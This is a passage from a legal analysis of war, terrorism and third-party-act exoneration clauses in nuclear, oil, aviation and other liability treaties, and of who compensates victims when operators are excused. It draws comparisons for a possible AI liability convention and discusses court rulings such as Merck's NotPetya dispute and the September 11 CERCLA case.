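The sole-cause condition should rarely let an operator escape liability when the attacker came through its site, because a determined lawyer can nearly always find a lapse in a large organisation. It mainly protects operators from liability for attacks they had no part in. The precaution condition gives a careful operator a real prospect of escaping liability and a direct reason to spend on security. But it brings back the kind of trial that strict liability was supposed to avoid, with experts disputing what a reasonable operator would have done. The operator carries the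 burden of proof, which helps victims, but victims still have to answer evidence about a security system they have never seen. The test also presupposes agreement on what security is appropriate for the activity, which is easier to reach for a chemical plant than for a new industry.

### Terrorism under the nuclear conventions

The treaties on nuclear power never mention terrorism, so an operator seeking exoneration for a terrorist attack would have to argue that it falls under one of the four events in the armed-conflict clause. The IAEA's expert group considered this question in 2005 and concluded that the drafters had not meant to include terrorism. The group's view does not bind a court, but the IAEA explanatory text states that the negotiating records of both the 1963 convention and the 1997 protocol confirm it, and nothing in the treaties contradicts it.

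The weakest point is the word "hostilities", which could refer to violence below the level of an armed conflict and so might cover a large terrorist attack. The expert group rejected that reading too, endorsing the view that the whole phrase refers to armed conflict, whether between states or within one. The modern law of war excludes riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence" from armed conflict inside a country. One bombing by a group that has not been fighting the government would therefore leave the operator liable, however many people it killed. Several treaties against terrorism draw the same boundary by excluding what armed forces do during an armed conflict.

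In 2019 the group considered computer attacks and, according to the IAEA text, saw no reason in principle to treat them differently from other terrorism. An operator is thus liable if a hacker takes over its control system, unless the hack amounts to an act of armed conflict and the incident is directly due to it. The operator would have to prove both, and the court hearing the claims would decide. This is perhaps the most useful statement in nuclear law for an AI convention, because it deals with an attack that crosses no border, needs no explosives and may never be traced to anyone. The burden of proof would largely decide the outcome in such a case, since an operator that cannot identify its attacker can hardly show that the attack was part of a war.

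#### What the operator owes after an attack

The Paris Convention covers a terrorist bombing with conventional explosives if the explosion leads to radiation damage. Under Article 3(b), damage from an accompanying non-nuclear event, such as the blast itself, counts as nuclear damage only to the extent that it cannot reasonably be separated from the radiation damage. If the explosion flattens a warehouse and fallout then contaminates the rubble, the operator is probably liable for the whole loss. If it only breaks the windows of a shop upwind, the shopkeeper's loss is not nuclear damage and she must rely on ordinary law.

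A failed attack can cost the operator money too. The text published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists the cost of preventive measures among the kinds of nuclear damage, to the extent that national law provides. These are reasonable measures that anyone takes after an event creating "a grave and imminent threat", even if no radiation escapes. If the police find a live bomb beside a store of spent fuel and the authorities evacuate the nearest town, the operator may have to pay for the evacuation. The treaty provides no compensation for responses to a hoax, because a false claim to have planted a bomb is little more than a rumour. If a credible threat turns out to be empty, courts would probably have to consider what the authorities knew at the time.

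#### Insurance and transport

Nuclear operators' liability for terrorism is broader than their insurance cover. *Nuclear Liability Laws*, an undated paper that draws on the expert group's work, reports that many insurers excluded terrorism from their policies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers have since restored some cover, and several governments sell operators the missing part for a premium. A speaker in Canada's parliament described the same problem in that country's legislation, saying that the operator is absolutely liable for a terrorist attack, regardless of negligence, while insurers would cover only 20 per cent (openparliament.ca). The expert group was less worried about cyber-attacks, noting in 2019 that nuclear operators' liability policies generally did not exclude them.

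Under the nuclear conventions, an operator is liable whether a release began as an accident or as a breach of security. This weighs heavily on operators that send material by road or sea, because they remain liable while someone else is carrying it. *Nuclear Liability Laws* advises them to write security duties into the contract of carriage, in line with the international convention on protecting nuclear material. A rule without a third-party defence can therefore still improve security, because operators have a strong reason to guard their shipments even though doing so would not help them in court.

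### Terrorism at sea

Whether terrorism excuses a shipowner depends on whether it falls under the war defence or the stricter third-party defence, which requires the third party's act to be the sole cause of the damage. If the ship's lookout was asleep, the third-party defence would fail, but the war defence might still succeed. The classification also affects whether victims can claim from the international fund that supplements the shipowner's liability.

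In October 2002 al-Qaeda suicide bombers rammed a small boat full of explosives into the French tanker *Limburg* off Yemen, killing a crew member and spilling tens of thousands of barrels of crude. If a court had applied the oil convention to such an attack, the owner would surely have pleaded both defences. For the war defence, it could have pointed out that the United States considered itself at war with al-Qaeda at the time, and argued that the convention includes the looser word "hostilities" alongside "war" to cover violence that is not a formal war.

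A terrorist attack on a ship probably belongs under the oil convention's third-party defence. If any organised political violence counted as hostilities, the sole-cause condition would apply to blackmailers and vandals but not to terrorists, who are more dangerous and whom a shipowner has most reason to guard against. The nuclear experts' reading of "hostilities" supports this view, although it concerns a different treaty and the oil convention uses the word "war" where the nuclear texts use "armed conflict". An attack by a group already fighting a civil war along the coast would be a different case.

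On this view the owner of a ship like the *Limburg* has a fairly good defence, because a tanker under way can do little to stop an attack by a fast boat. But a claimant would ask whether the owner had received warnings, whether the crew kept a proper watch, and whether the ship needed to be there. A failing on any of these points could mean that the attackers did not "wholly" cause the damage.

### Treaties and statutes that excuse terrorism by name

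Annex VI to the Environmental Protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, which states adopted in 2005, makes operators of expeditions, research stations and tourist voyages pay for cleaning up an environmental emergency if they fail to respond to it themselves. Article 8 excuses an operator that proves that an act of terrorism caused the emergency, and a separate item excuses acts of belligerency against the operator's activities. Unlike the article's defence for natural disasters, the terrorism defence does not require the operator to have taken all reasonable preventive measures.

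India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 did something similar in national law. Section 5 adopted the armed-conflict clause of the nuclear conventions and added terrorism to it. The addition supports the expert group's reading of the conventions, since India's parliament had no need to name terrorism if the original four terms already covered it. The government took on the liability in such cases, so the clause is less harsh on victims than it looks.

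In December 2025 India replaced the 2010 statute with the SHANTI Act, which opens nuclear power to private companies. The new Act appears to keep terrorism among the grounds that exempt an operator from liability. The exemption matters more than it did in 2010, when the state owned every operator and the clause mostly affected which public body paid. It may now determine whether a private company or the taxpayer bears the loss.

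Exonerating terrorism by name makes liability in the case of the open gate depend on the intruder's motive. If he had a private grudge, neither Annex VI nor the Indian Act would excuse the operator, because neither has a general defence for third-party acts. If he had a political cause, both could excuse the operator despite the open gate. The damage and the operator's carelessness are the same in both cases. The operator would have a strong incentive to look for evidence of a political motive, though it cannot influence the motive and very often cannot prove it. Annex VI also does not define terrorism, so a court would first have to choose among the competing definitions in national and international law.

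### Stolen nuclear material

An operator remains liable for nuclear fuel after it is stolen. This follows from the treaties' rules on who is liable, although those rules do not mention theft. Article 3 of the Paris Convention makes an operator liable for incidents involving substances that came from its installation, wherever the incident happens. If the fuel has passed through several sites, Article 5(c), reprinted in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Liability and Transport* (2023), limits liability to the operator of the last one, or to a later operator who took charge of the fuel or accepted liability in writing. A thief who takes the fuel does not count as a later operator, because only someone the public authority has designated or recognised can be an operator.

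The same reasoning applies to theft during transport. Under Article 4, the sending operator is liable until the receiving operator takes charge of the material or agrees in writing to an earlier transfer. If thieves take the material on the way, liability normally stays with the sender. The haulage company is liable only if it has asked to take the operator's place, the operator has consented and the authorities have approved.

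The exception in Article 5(a) works rather badly when nuclear material is stolen. Under that article, if the material is inside another nuclear installation when it causes damage, nobody who held it earlier is liable. If a saboteur stole fuel from a careless operator and hid it at a second plant, the second plant's operator would owe compensation for a release from material it never knew it had. The rule makes sense for lawful deliveries, which the drafters presumably had in mind.

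#### How long the liability lasts

Under the 1963 Vienna Convention, victims normally have ten years from a nuclear incident to sue. If the incident involves stolen material, they must also sue within twenty years of the theft. If thieves take fuel in 2030 and it injures people in 2045, the victims must sue by 2050 rather than 2055. If the injuries happen in 2051, they have no claim. The same limit applies to material that an operator has lost, jettisoned or abandoned. It protects the operator, and above all its insurer, from indefinite liability.

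The 1997 protocol deleted the twenty-year limit on claims involving stolen material. According to the IAEA, the negotiators thought such events too rare to need their own rule. Article 8 of the current Paris Convention has no separate limit either. Under both amended texts, the period for suing runs only from the incident, so if fuel stolen in 2030 injures someone in 2060, that person can sue until 2090, subject to a shorter period once she knows of the damage and of the operator. The drafters do not seem to have considered this a large concession, but it means that an operator's liability for a theft has no final date. The twenty-year limit still applies to states that have joined only the 1963 text, including Russia and Ukraine.

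#### Material the maker has sold

The nuclear conventions exclude finished radioactive sources for hospitals and factories, so none of this applies to them. Some of these sources are strong enough to kill, and people have died after exposure to them, so low risk cannot be the reason for the exclusion. *Nuclear Liability Laws* explains it by the fact that the installation that made the source loses control of it after the sale. The paper considers it unjust to hold that installation strictly liable if the source escapes years later. A terrorist who wanted to spread radiation would probably find it easier to rob a hospital than a reactor, so the conventions do not cover the more plausible kind of theft. The IAEA's expert group discussed a separate treaty for such sources in 2014 and 2015. Most members saw no need for one and preferred to rely on national law, with a recommendation that states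 require insurance from anyone licensed to hold a highly active source.

Under these rules, an operator stays liable for what a thief does with something dangerous stolen from it, but a maker that lawfully hands over something dangerous is not liable for what the recipient does with it. An AI developer whose model weights are stolen would resemble the operator. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download is closer to the maker, though it has sold nothing and can never get the weights back.

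### Which versions are in force

The nuclear and oil clauses are in force. The Paris Convention now applies in its 2004 version. Some states are bound by only the 1963 Vienna text, and others also by its 1997 amendment. Most parties to the oil convention have moved to the 1992 version, but a few remain bound by the 1969 version. The Space Liability Convention is also in force and has neither an armed-conflict clause nor a third-party defence.

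The other treaties are not in force. No state has ratified the Lugano Convention, and the Basel Protocol has fewer than the twenty ratifications it needs. Annex VI requires the approval of every state that had a vote on Antarctic matters when it was adopted, and some have still not given it. No court has therefore applied the precaution condition as treaty law, and the express exoneration for terrorism has operated only in national statutes such as India's. Drafters who borrowed either provision for an AI convention would have little practice to learn from.

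The table lists the five patterns of exoneration. Each of the last four columns gives the outcome for one kind of attack, under the readings that seem most likely.

| Pattern | Examples | Saboteur with a private grudge, gate left open | Terrorist, gate left open | Terrorist, good security | Act of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pattern: armed-conflict clause only | Paris and Vienna Conventions (in force) | Operator pays | Operator pays | Operator pays | Excused |
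| Oil pattern: armed-conflict clause and third-party-act clause with the sole-cause condition | Oil convention (in force); Basel Protocol (not in force) | Operator pays | Operator pays | Excused if nothing else contributed | Excused |
| Precaution pattern: armed-conflict clause and third-party-act clause with the precaution condition | Lugano Convention (not in force) | Operator probably pays | Operator probably pays | Excused | Excused |
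| Terrorism-excluding pattern: armed-conflict clause and express exoneration for terrorism | Annex VI on Antarctica (not in force); India's 2010 Act (replaced in 2025) | Operator pays | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| No-exoneration pattern: no defence for war or third-party acts | Space Liability Convention, for damage on the ground or to aircraft (in force) | Launching state pays | Launching state pays | Launching state pays | Launching state pays |

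## Who pays when an exoneration clause applies

If a court accepts that an artillery strike or a saboteur excuses the operator, the operator owes nothing to a farmer whose land was contaminated, even though she has proved her loss. Its insurer normally owes her nothing either, because a liability policy covers only what the operator must pay. Depending on the industry, a fund, a government or the attacker might compensate her, but sometimes nobody does.

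Nuclear law provides a second layer of compensation, but victims cannot draw on it when an exoneration clause applies. Under the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963, a group of European states adds public funds to what the operator pays. Those funds cover only damage for which an operator is liable under the Paris Convention. The oil pollution treaties avoid this problem for sabotage, though not for war.

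### The oil fund

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Fund, which more than 120 states have joined, tops up what shipowners pay after tanker spills. Its founding treaty, the 1992 Fund Convention, appears in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025). Article 4 requires the fund to pay anyone who could not get full compensation from the shipowner, including when the shipowner was not liable. The fund therefore pays when sabotage or an exceptional natural disaster excuses the owner.

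War is the exception, because the fund owes nothing if it proves that the damage resulted from one of the four events in the shipowner's war defence. The victims of such a spill therefore get nothing from the fund or the shipowner.

The distinction between terrorism and hostilities therefore matters much more to victims than to a careful shipowner, who is not liable in either case. A fishing village is entitled to compensation if the attackers were terrorists, but not if they were fighting a war. The fund has a financial reason to argue that an attack was an act of war, but it bears the burden of proof. In February 2025 explosions damaged the hull of the tanker *Seajewel* off the Italian port of Savona, and investigators suspected mines. If its oil had reached the beaches and nobody had identified the attackers, the fund would have struggled to prove an act of war and would probably have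 had to pay. Victims do not have to identify the ship either, as long as they can prove that the oil came from one.

The fund pays up to 203 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR) per incident. The SDR is an International Monetary Fund accounting unit worth roughly $1.40, so the limit is a little under $300 million. States can also join a Supplementary Fund, which raises the limit to SDR 750 million, or about $1 billion. Both limits include whatever the shipowner has paid. In an ordinary spill from a very large tanker, the owner might pay SDR 90 million and the fund another 113 million. If sabotage excuses the owner, the fund can pay the whole 203 million, so the total available to victims stays the same.

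Companies in member states that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year finance the fund. After a large spill, the fund splits the bill among them in proportion to the tonnage each received in the year before the incident. If they received 1.5 billion tonnes in total, a full payout of SDR 203 million would cost them less than three US cents a barrel.

By 2025 the funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid about $1 billion, so most payouts were modest. When claims from a large spill exceed the limit, every victim receives the same proportion of their claim, and the fund often holds money back until it knows the total claimed. After the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the fund at first paid only 15 per cent of each assessed claim.

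### The aviation convention

States designed one convention specifically for terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover for airlines and flights stopped, and governments had to provide insurance before air traffic could resume. Within weeks, industry groups asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, for a treaty to limit airlines' liability. In 2009 a conference in Montreal adopted a convention on damage to people on the ground from "unlawful interference" with aircraft, meaning hijacking, sabotage and similar crimes.

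ICAO's *Draft Convention on Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties* (2008) already contains most of the design. The airline is strictly liable for the damage, even though it is a victim of the crime, but only up to a cap that depends on the aircraft's weight. In the draft, the cap ranges from SDR 750,000 for the lightest aircraft to SDR 700 million for those over 500 tonnes. The airliners that hit the World Trade Center would each have had a cap of SDR 300 million. An international fund pays above the cap, and the adopted text limits it to SDR 3 billion per event, around $4 billion. Insurers paid something like $40 billion after the September 2001 attacks, so the fund would have fallen far short if a court had treated them as a single event.

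Passengers and shippers finance the fund through a charge on each ticket and each tonne of cargo. Unlike the oil fund, it would collect much of its money in advance. In 2008 the negotiators were still undecided about whether it should hold a quarter or all of its maximum payout within four years. If insurers withdraw again, the fund can take over the airline's share as well. Victims can sue only the airline, the fund, and anyone who committed, organised or financed the attack. The airline's right to recover its money from others is also limited, since it cannot pursue aircraft lessors, banks or a manufacturer that followed the mandatory design rules.

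The draft's chapter on airline liability has no armed-conflict clause. The airline is liable "upon condition only that the damage was caused by an aircraft in flight". War matters indirectly, because the damage must result from an offence under one of two older treaties against hijacking and sabotage. If a rebel group shot down an airliner and the wreckage fell on a town, the victims would have a strong claim. If a regular army shot it down by mistake in wartime, the victims would have to show that the soldiers had committed such an offence, which requires intent. In that case the airline and the fund would probably not be liable, and the victims would have to rely on other law.

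The convention has never entered into force. It needs 35 ratifications, and the ratifying states must have enough air traffic to finance the fund, which in practice requires either the United States or most of the European Union. Airlines had wanted an unbreakable cap on their liability in return for paying for crimes they did not commit, but the negotiators let victims break it in cases of recklessness. The convention also leaves each state to decide whether to cover domestic flights, although all four aircraft hijacked in September 2001 were on domestic flights. The main reason it has not entered into force is probably that governments lost interest after insurers returned to the market and no comparable attack followed.

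### The state in the operator's place

Under India's 2010 nuclear act, the government was liable to victims whenever the act excused the operator, up to the rupee equivalent of SDR 300 million (about $420 million). The operator's limit was much lower, at 15 billion rupees (about $160 million). The 2025 act appears to keep this arrangement.

Germany's Atomic Energy Act goes further and sets aside the exoneration in Article 9 of the Paris Convention, so a German operator is liable even for war damage. Liability is otherwise unlimited, but in these cases the act caps it at €2.5 billion, which is also the limit of the state's indemnity to the operator. Victims abroad benefit only if their own country treats German victims equally well.

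*Exceptional Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (Luhaibi, Bentria and colleagues, 2026) argues that states must pay in such cases even without a statute like these, because exonerating the operator necessarily shifts responsibility to the state, which has a general duty to protect the public. This is an attractive policy but a weak reading of the treaties. The paper itself reports that the negotiators of the 1997 Vienna Protocol discussed making the state liable in the operator's place and did not adopt the idea. The Vienna Convention does require the state to make up a shortfall in the operator's insurance, but only for claims that victims have established against the operator, and there are no such claims if the operator is excused.

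Luhaibi and colleagues also set out the arguments against a state duty to compensate victims. Critics point out that governments do not compensate the victims of explosives factories, and that licensing an activity is not a promise to pay for the harm it causes. These are reasonable objections to a general duty, but they are less convincing where the operator is excused. The state has also joined a treaty that stops victims from suing the operator under ordinary law, so it has a stronger obligation to offer them something in return.

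States can find the money when they want to. After the Fukushima accident, Japan created a state-backed fund of more than nine trillion yen for an operator that had unlimited liability but could not pay. Eleven days after the September 2001 attacks, the United States capped the airlines' liability at their insurance and created a compensation fund for the injured and bereaved. Claimants had to give up the right to sue the airlines. The fund paid about $7 billion in under three years. But Congress chose to create it, and victims in a poorer country or across a border could not have counted on such a fund.

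### State-backed terrorism insurance

Several governments also back private insurance against terrorism. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover on the same terms as their other cover, and the government shares the losses. The 2019 renewal runs to the end of 2027. The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the lines the act covers. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion.

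An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million in losses would therefore bear the first $200 million. The government would pay $400 million of the remaining $500 million. It can later recover much of this money through surcharges on commercial policies, and in some cases it must. In Britain, insurers instead pay premiums into a common pool, Pool Re, which was founded after IRA bombings in the City of London in the early 1990s. The Treasury lends the pool money if it runs out.

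These schemes are a poor substitute for liability because they protect only people who bought insurance. If terrorists blew up a chemical plant in Texas, the plant's owner could claim for the buildings, and so could an insured shop next door. A family in an uninsured house would get nothing, and neither would a Mexican farmer downwind. The act does not cover ordinary household policies in any case. The American scheme treats war more generously than most treaties do. It excludes only wars that Congress has declared, which last happened in 1942, and injured workers keep their cover even then.

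The decision to certify is also political. The Treasury certified no attack in the programme's first two decades, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. This probably cost victims little in most cases, because the losses were too small for the federal share to matter.

### Making the wrongdoer pay

Recourse against the person who deliberately caused the damage is available almost everywhere. The oil conventions preserve it for the shipowner and the fund, and the aviation convention lets victims sue those who planned or financed the attack. A state that sponsored the attack may be able to pay when a terrorist has no money, but state immunity usually prevents foreign courts from hearing the case. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Germany was immune from Italian lawsuits over war crimes committed by its army, however serious the crimes were.

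States do sometimes pay under enough pressure. In 2003 Libya agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion to the families of the 270 people killed in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. Libya tied the instalments to the lifting of sanctions and its removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, so the last payment came twenty years after the bombing.

#### Iraq

The United Nations Compensation Commission is the most successful scheme for compensating war damage. In 1991 the Security Council held Iraq liable for any direct loss from its invasion of Kuwait, including environmental damage, and set up the commission to decide claims. Victims did not have to sue anyone, and it did not matter whether a pipeline operator would have been excused under the liability rules that applied to it. The largest award, $14.7 billion, went to an operator, Kuwait's state oil company, for losses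 from the burning oil wells.

The commission received about 2.7 million claims for $352 billion and awarded $52 billion. It put individuals first, gave many of them fixed sums on simple evidence, and began paying the injured and bereaved in 1994. The money came from a share of Iraq's oil revenue, at first 30 per cent and later much less. Payments stopped between 2014 and 2018 while Iraq was fighting Islamic State, and the last instalment went to Kuwait in January 2022. Every successful claimant eventually received the full award, but only because Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council could control its oil exports.

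#### Ukraine

Russia has a veto in the Security Council, so Ukraine's allies have had to build a compensation scheme without the Council. They have planned it in stages, with a register of claims, a commission to decide them and a fund to pay them.

The register, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, accepts claims for losses since 24 February 2022 in 43 categories, of which 21 are for individuals, 11 for companies and 11 for the Ukrainian state, according to the LB.ua news report *Уже подано 200 тисяч заяв а очікуються мільйони* (2026). *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (Cunningham, 2026) put the number of claims at 210,000 in November 2026. At the end of September, the register had entered just over 65,000 of the 195,000 claims then filed, according to the news agency УНН's *Міжнародний Реєстр збитків відкрив для подання всі 43 категорії заяв* (2026). An entry means that a claim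 is admissible, but the claim may not have been valued yet.

The commission does not exist yet. In The Hague in December 2025, states signed the convention creating it, but it needs 25 ratifications and enough initial funding to begin work (Kyiv Post, *Ireland Joins First 5 Nations to Ratify Ukraine Claims Commission*, 2026). LB.ua counted ten ratifications in mid-November 2026. About ten days later, Ukraine's foreign minister said 13 more were needed, which implies twelve states had ratified (Fakti.bg, *Ukraine calls for swift ratifications of tribunal against Russia*). The EU promised €1 million towards the cost of setting up the commission (Just Security, 2026).

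More than four years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the compensation scheme has paid no claims, and nobody has secured the money to pay them. *Ukraine has created a registry of environmental damage caused by Russian aggression* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Russia is meant to finance the fund, and gives an official estimate of 8.5 trillion hryvnias, about $190 billion, for environmental damage alone. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank assets in 2022, but those assets still belonged to Russia. In December 2025 EU leaders considered backing a loan to Ukraine with the assets held in Europe, but decided to borrow on the EU's own credit instead.

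### Speed, amount and certainty

The table compares the payers on the assumption that the operator is already excused.

| Payer | Sabotage or terrorism | War | Most it can pay | Speed | Main risk to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil fund | Pays | Does not pay | SDR 203 million, or SDR 750 million with the Supplementary Fund | Months to years, slower when claims exceed the limit | The fund proves an act of war |
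| 2009 aviation convention | Airline, then fund | No express defence, but an army's mistake is probably not covered | SDR 3 billion per event from the fund | Advance payments for urgent needs | Not in force |
| Indian government, 2010 act | Pays for terrorism | Pays | SDR 300 million | Untested | The limit is low for a major disaster |
| US terrorism insurance | Pays policyholders | Excludes only declared wars | $100 billion a year | As fast as ordinary insurance claims | The victim had no policy |
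| UN commission on Iraq | Outside its mandate | Paid | $52 billion awarded | From three years to three decades | Iraq's oil revenue |
| Ukraine claims commission | Outside its mandate | Would pay | No limit set, and no money yet | No payments by late 2026 | Russia refuses to pay |

The oil fund probably offers the best combination of the three. Its total is small, but victims of sabotage have a legal right to the money, the fund cannot avoid paying by blaming the shipowner, and importers must contribute. Its weakness is war damage, which only governments and defeated aggressors have paid for on any scale, and victims can seldom force either to pay.

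Victims across a border have the least protection. Suppose that shelling at Zaporizhzhia releases radiation and the wind carries it to a farm in Moldova. The armed-conflict clause excuses Energoatom. Ukraine's statutory guarantee applies when an operator lacks the assets to pay what it owes, and Energoatom would owe nothing. The register accepts claims only for damage on Ukrainian territory, so the Moldovan farmer could not file a claim there. She would depend on her own government to compensate her or take up her claim with Russia.

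## How courts and insurers have applied war exclusions to attacks short of war

No court or tribunal appears to have decided whether a cyberattack can excuse an operator under a liability convention's war clause. The closest evidence comes from insurance policies, which have excluded war since the eighteenth century, and from an American clean-up statute with an "act of war" defence.

Insurance rulings are an imperfect guide to how courts would read a war defence in a treaty, because courts resolve ambiguity in an exclusion against the insurer that wrote it. That rule does not apply to treaties, since states write them and the operator has no more say in the wording than the victim. Courts instead give the words their ordinary meaning in light of the treaty's purpose. A war defence could therefore succeed under a treaty on facts where an insurer's war exclusion would fail.

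### Merck and the NotPetya attack

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to file tax data. Attackers had broken into the developer's update system, so customers received the malware as a routine update. It encrypted their data and demanded a ransom. Merck, an American drug company with an office in Ukraine, lost about 10,000 machines within ninety seconds and more than 40,000 in all. The malware reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the country's largest oil producer.

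Merck put its losses from a cyberattack at more than $1.4 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. It had $1.75 billion of property insurance above a $150 million deductible, and the policies expressly covered corrupted data. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or their agents. The insurers' consultants had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack.

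Many of the insurers settled, but eight of them, with $699,475,000 at stake, appealed. They conceded that "warlike" might not fit but argued that "hostile" covers any act of ill will by a government. The New Jersey Appellate Division rejected this in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), holding that the exclusion requires military action and does not apply to an attack on a civilian software company and its civilian customers, whether or not a government ordered it. The insurers had used much the same wording for years while cyberattacks became common, and the trial judge had concluded that Merck was entitled to expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare.

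The older cases were consistent with this. Courts had applied war exclusions to veterans' claims over Agent Orange, which had no use except in the Vietnam War, and to a factory near Saigon that burned down after a military flare landed on it. They had refused to treat a collision between two merchant ships as a war loss, although the ships were sailing in convoy only because of the war.

The ruling is weakest where it says the attack took place "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in its east since 2014. If Russia did release NotPetya to damage the Ukrainian economy, the attack had more to do with that conflict than the court acknowledged. The parties disputed Russia's role, but neither court settled the question because neither thought it mattered.

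The insurers appealed again, to the New Jersey Supreme Court, where business groups filed a brief supporting Merck (National Association of Manufacturers, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2023). The parties settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, days before the hearing. The food company Mondelez and its insurer Zurich had settled a similar dispute in 2022. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), thinks an English court might well decide a case like Merck's differently.

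Much of this reasoning would carry over to a convention. The events the treaties list are, if anything, narrower than "hostile action in time of peace". A nuclear operator that suffered a radioactive release because of malware like NotPetya would probably have to pay, unless it could tie the attack to the fighting in eastern Ukraine. The court would then have to decide who was responsible for the attack, a question the New Jersey courts avoided.

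### The hijacked 747

On 6 September 1970 two members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP) hijacked a Pan American jumbo jet over London. The plane flew to Beirut and then to Cairo, where the hijackers blew it up after everyone had left. The airline's ordinary insurers argued that war, warlike operations, insurrection or another excluded event had caused the loss. The federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, ruled against them on every exclusion in *Pan American World Airways Inc v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co* (1974).

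The court defined "insurrection", a term that also appears in the nuclear and oil conventions, as a violent uprising by a group acting for the specific purpose of overthrowing the government and seizing its powers. The group can have this purpose even if it has no hope of success. In an earlier case, a small band of Puerto Rican nationalists had attacked several towns, and the judges thought a jury could call that an insurrection if the leaders really hoped to bring the government down. The PFLP did not meet the definition because the evidence did not show that it was trying to overthrow the king in Jordan, where it was based. It wanted publicity and to strike a blow against the United States.

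The court held that "war" required fighting between governments, or between groups with significant attributes of a government. The PFLP claimed to be at war with the entire Western world, which the court dismissed as propaganda. Several states gave the group money, but that did not make it a government or an agent of one. Many criminal hacking groups have a comparable relationship with a state that tolerates or pays them, so an operator would need better evidence than state funding to show that an attack by such a group was war.

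The court also looked only at the nearest cause of the loss, which it took to be two armed men rather than the conflict in the Middle East. But it accepted a rule that can help the side pleading war: if property is seized and later destroyed, the law attributes the destruction to the seizure. The House of Lords had applied this rule to a neutral ship that sank through an ordinary peril of the sea after Japan captured it during the war with Russia. By analogy, an accident caused by neglect at the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant would count as a result of its capture. The analogy is loose, since the rule decides which insurer pays an owner for lost property, not whether an operator must compensate other people.

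The insurers had the unusually heavy burden of showing that theirs was the only reasonable reading of at least one of the excluded terms. It also counted against them that hijacking was a known risk and that they had not adopted the explicit exclusion London underwriters had already drafted for it.

### September 11 as an act of war

Forty years later the same court reached the opposite result under a statute. After the World Trade Center collapsed, a developer, Cedar & Washington, had to pay to remove toxic dust from a nearby building it was turning into a hotel. It sued the owner and lessees of the towers and the airlines under CERCLA, the federal hazardous-waste law, which imposes strict liability for clean-up costs. A defendant avoids liability if it proves that the release was "caused solely by" an act of God, an act of war or an unrelated third party.

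The Second Circuit's *In re September 11 Litigation* (2014) held that the attacks were an act of war. The hijackers belonged to no state, but the court did not think the statute required one. It gave weight to the President having called the attacks an act of war and Congress having authorised military force in response. It also reasoned that the defence exists for people who had no control over the disaster, and that the hijackers had taken all control of the planes and buildings from the defendants.

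The court said this did not contradict the Pan Am ruling because insurance policies and CERCLA serve different purposes. An all-risk policy exists to protect the policyholder from loss, so a narrow war exclusion gives the customer the cover it paid for. CERCLA exists to make those responsible for pollution pay for cleaning it up, so courts usually read its defences narrowly too. But making the airlines and landlords pay would not have served that purpose.

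The facts also differed from Merck's. The court described the attacks as "indistinguishable from military attack in purpose, scale, means, and effect", whereas NotPetya destroyed a great deal of data but there was no evidence that it had injured anyone. The two rulings suggest that a state's involvement is neither necessary nor sufficient for an act of war. Physical destruction on a military scale, and the government's reaction to it, may matter more.

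In their ruling, the judges declined to say whether any other terrorist attack would qualify. Gibbons Law Alert noted that it was the first time the defence had succeeded. According to *Acts of God, War, and Third Parties*, a law journal article, the court's definition of war is broader than the traditional one. The US Supreme Court refused to hear the case in December 2014.

The ruling would help a shipowner more than a nuclear operator, because the oil convention shares the phrase "act of war" with CERCLA, while the nuclear clause does not cover terrorism. The nuclear treaties separate war from terrorism, as does another American statute, the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets victims sue over international terrorism but excludes acts of war. The Second Circuit accepted that the same event can be both terrorism and an act of war under CERCLA, but not under the Anti-Terrorism Act.

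Cedar & Washington also argued that the dust would have been less harmful if the owners had managed their buildings differently. The court replied that an overwhelming event can be the sole cause even if others contributed, just as a tornado is the sole cause of the debris it scatters from buildings full of asbestos. If a court read "wholly caused" in the oil convention this way, a shipowner could still use the defence after a large enough attack, despite a minor lapse of its own.

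The defendants won on the written pleadings, before the developer, Cedar & Washington, could demand documents from them. Cedar & Washington had argued that the third-party defence was the better fit and that the defendants could not prove it without that exchange of evidence. A war defence that succeeds early can keep victims from learning what precautions the defendant took.

### Lloyd's rewrites the exclusion

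Insurers responded to disputes like Merck's by changing their policies. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many cyber insurers do business, told its insurers to exclude serious state-backed cyberattacks from standalone cyber policies starting 31 March 2023. Munich Re, a large cyber insurer, supported the requirement, according to Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023).

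Each policy must exclude losses from war, declared or not, unless a separate clause already does. It must also exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. It must specify whether it covers computers outside the affected state and how the parties will attribute an attack to a state.

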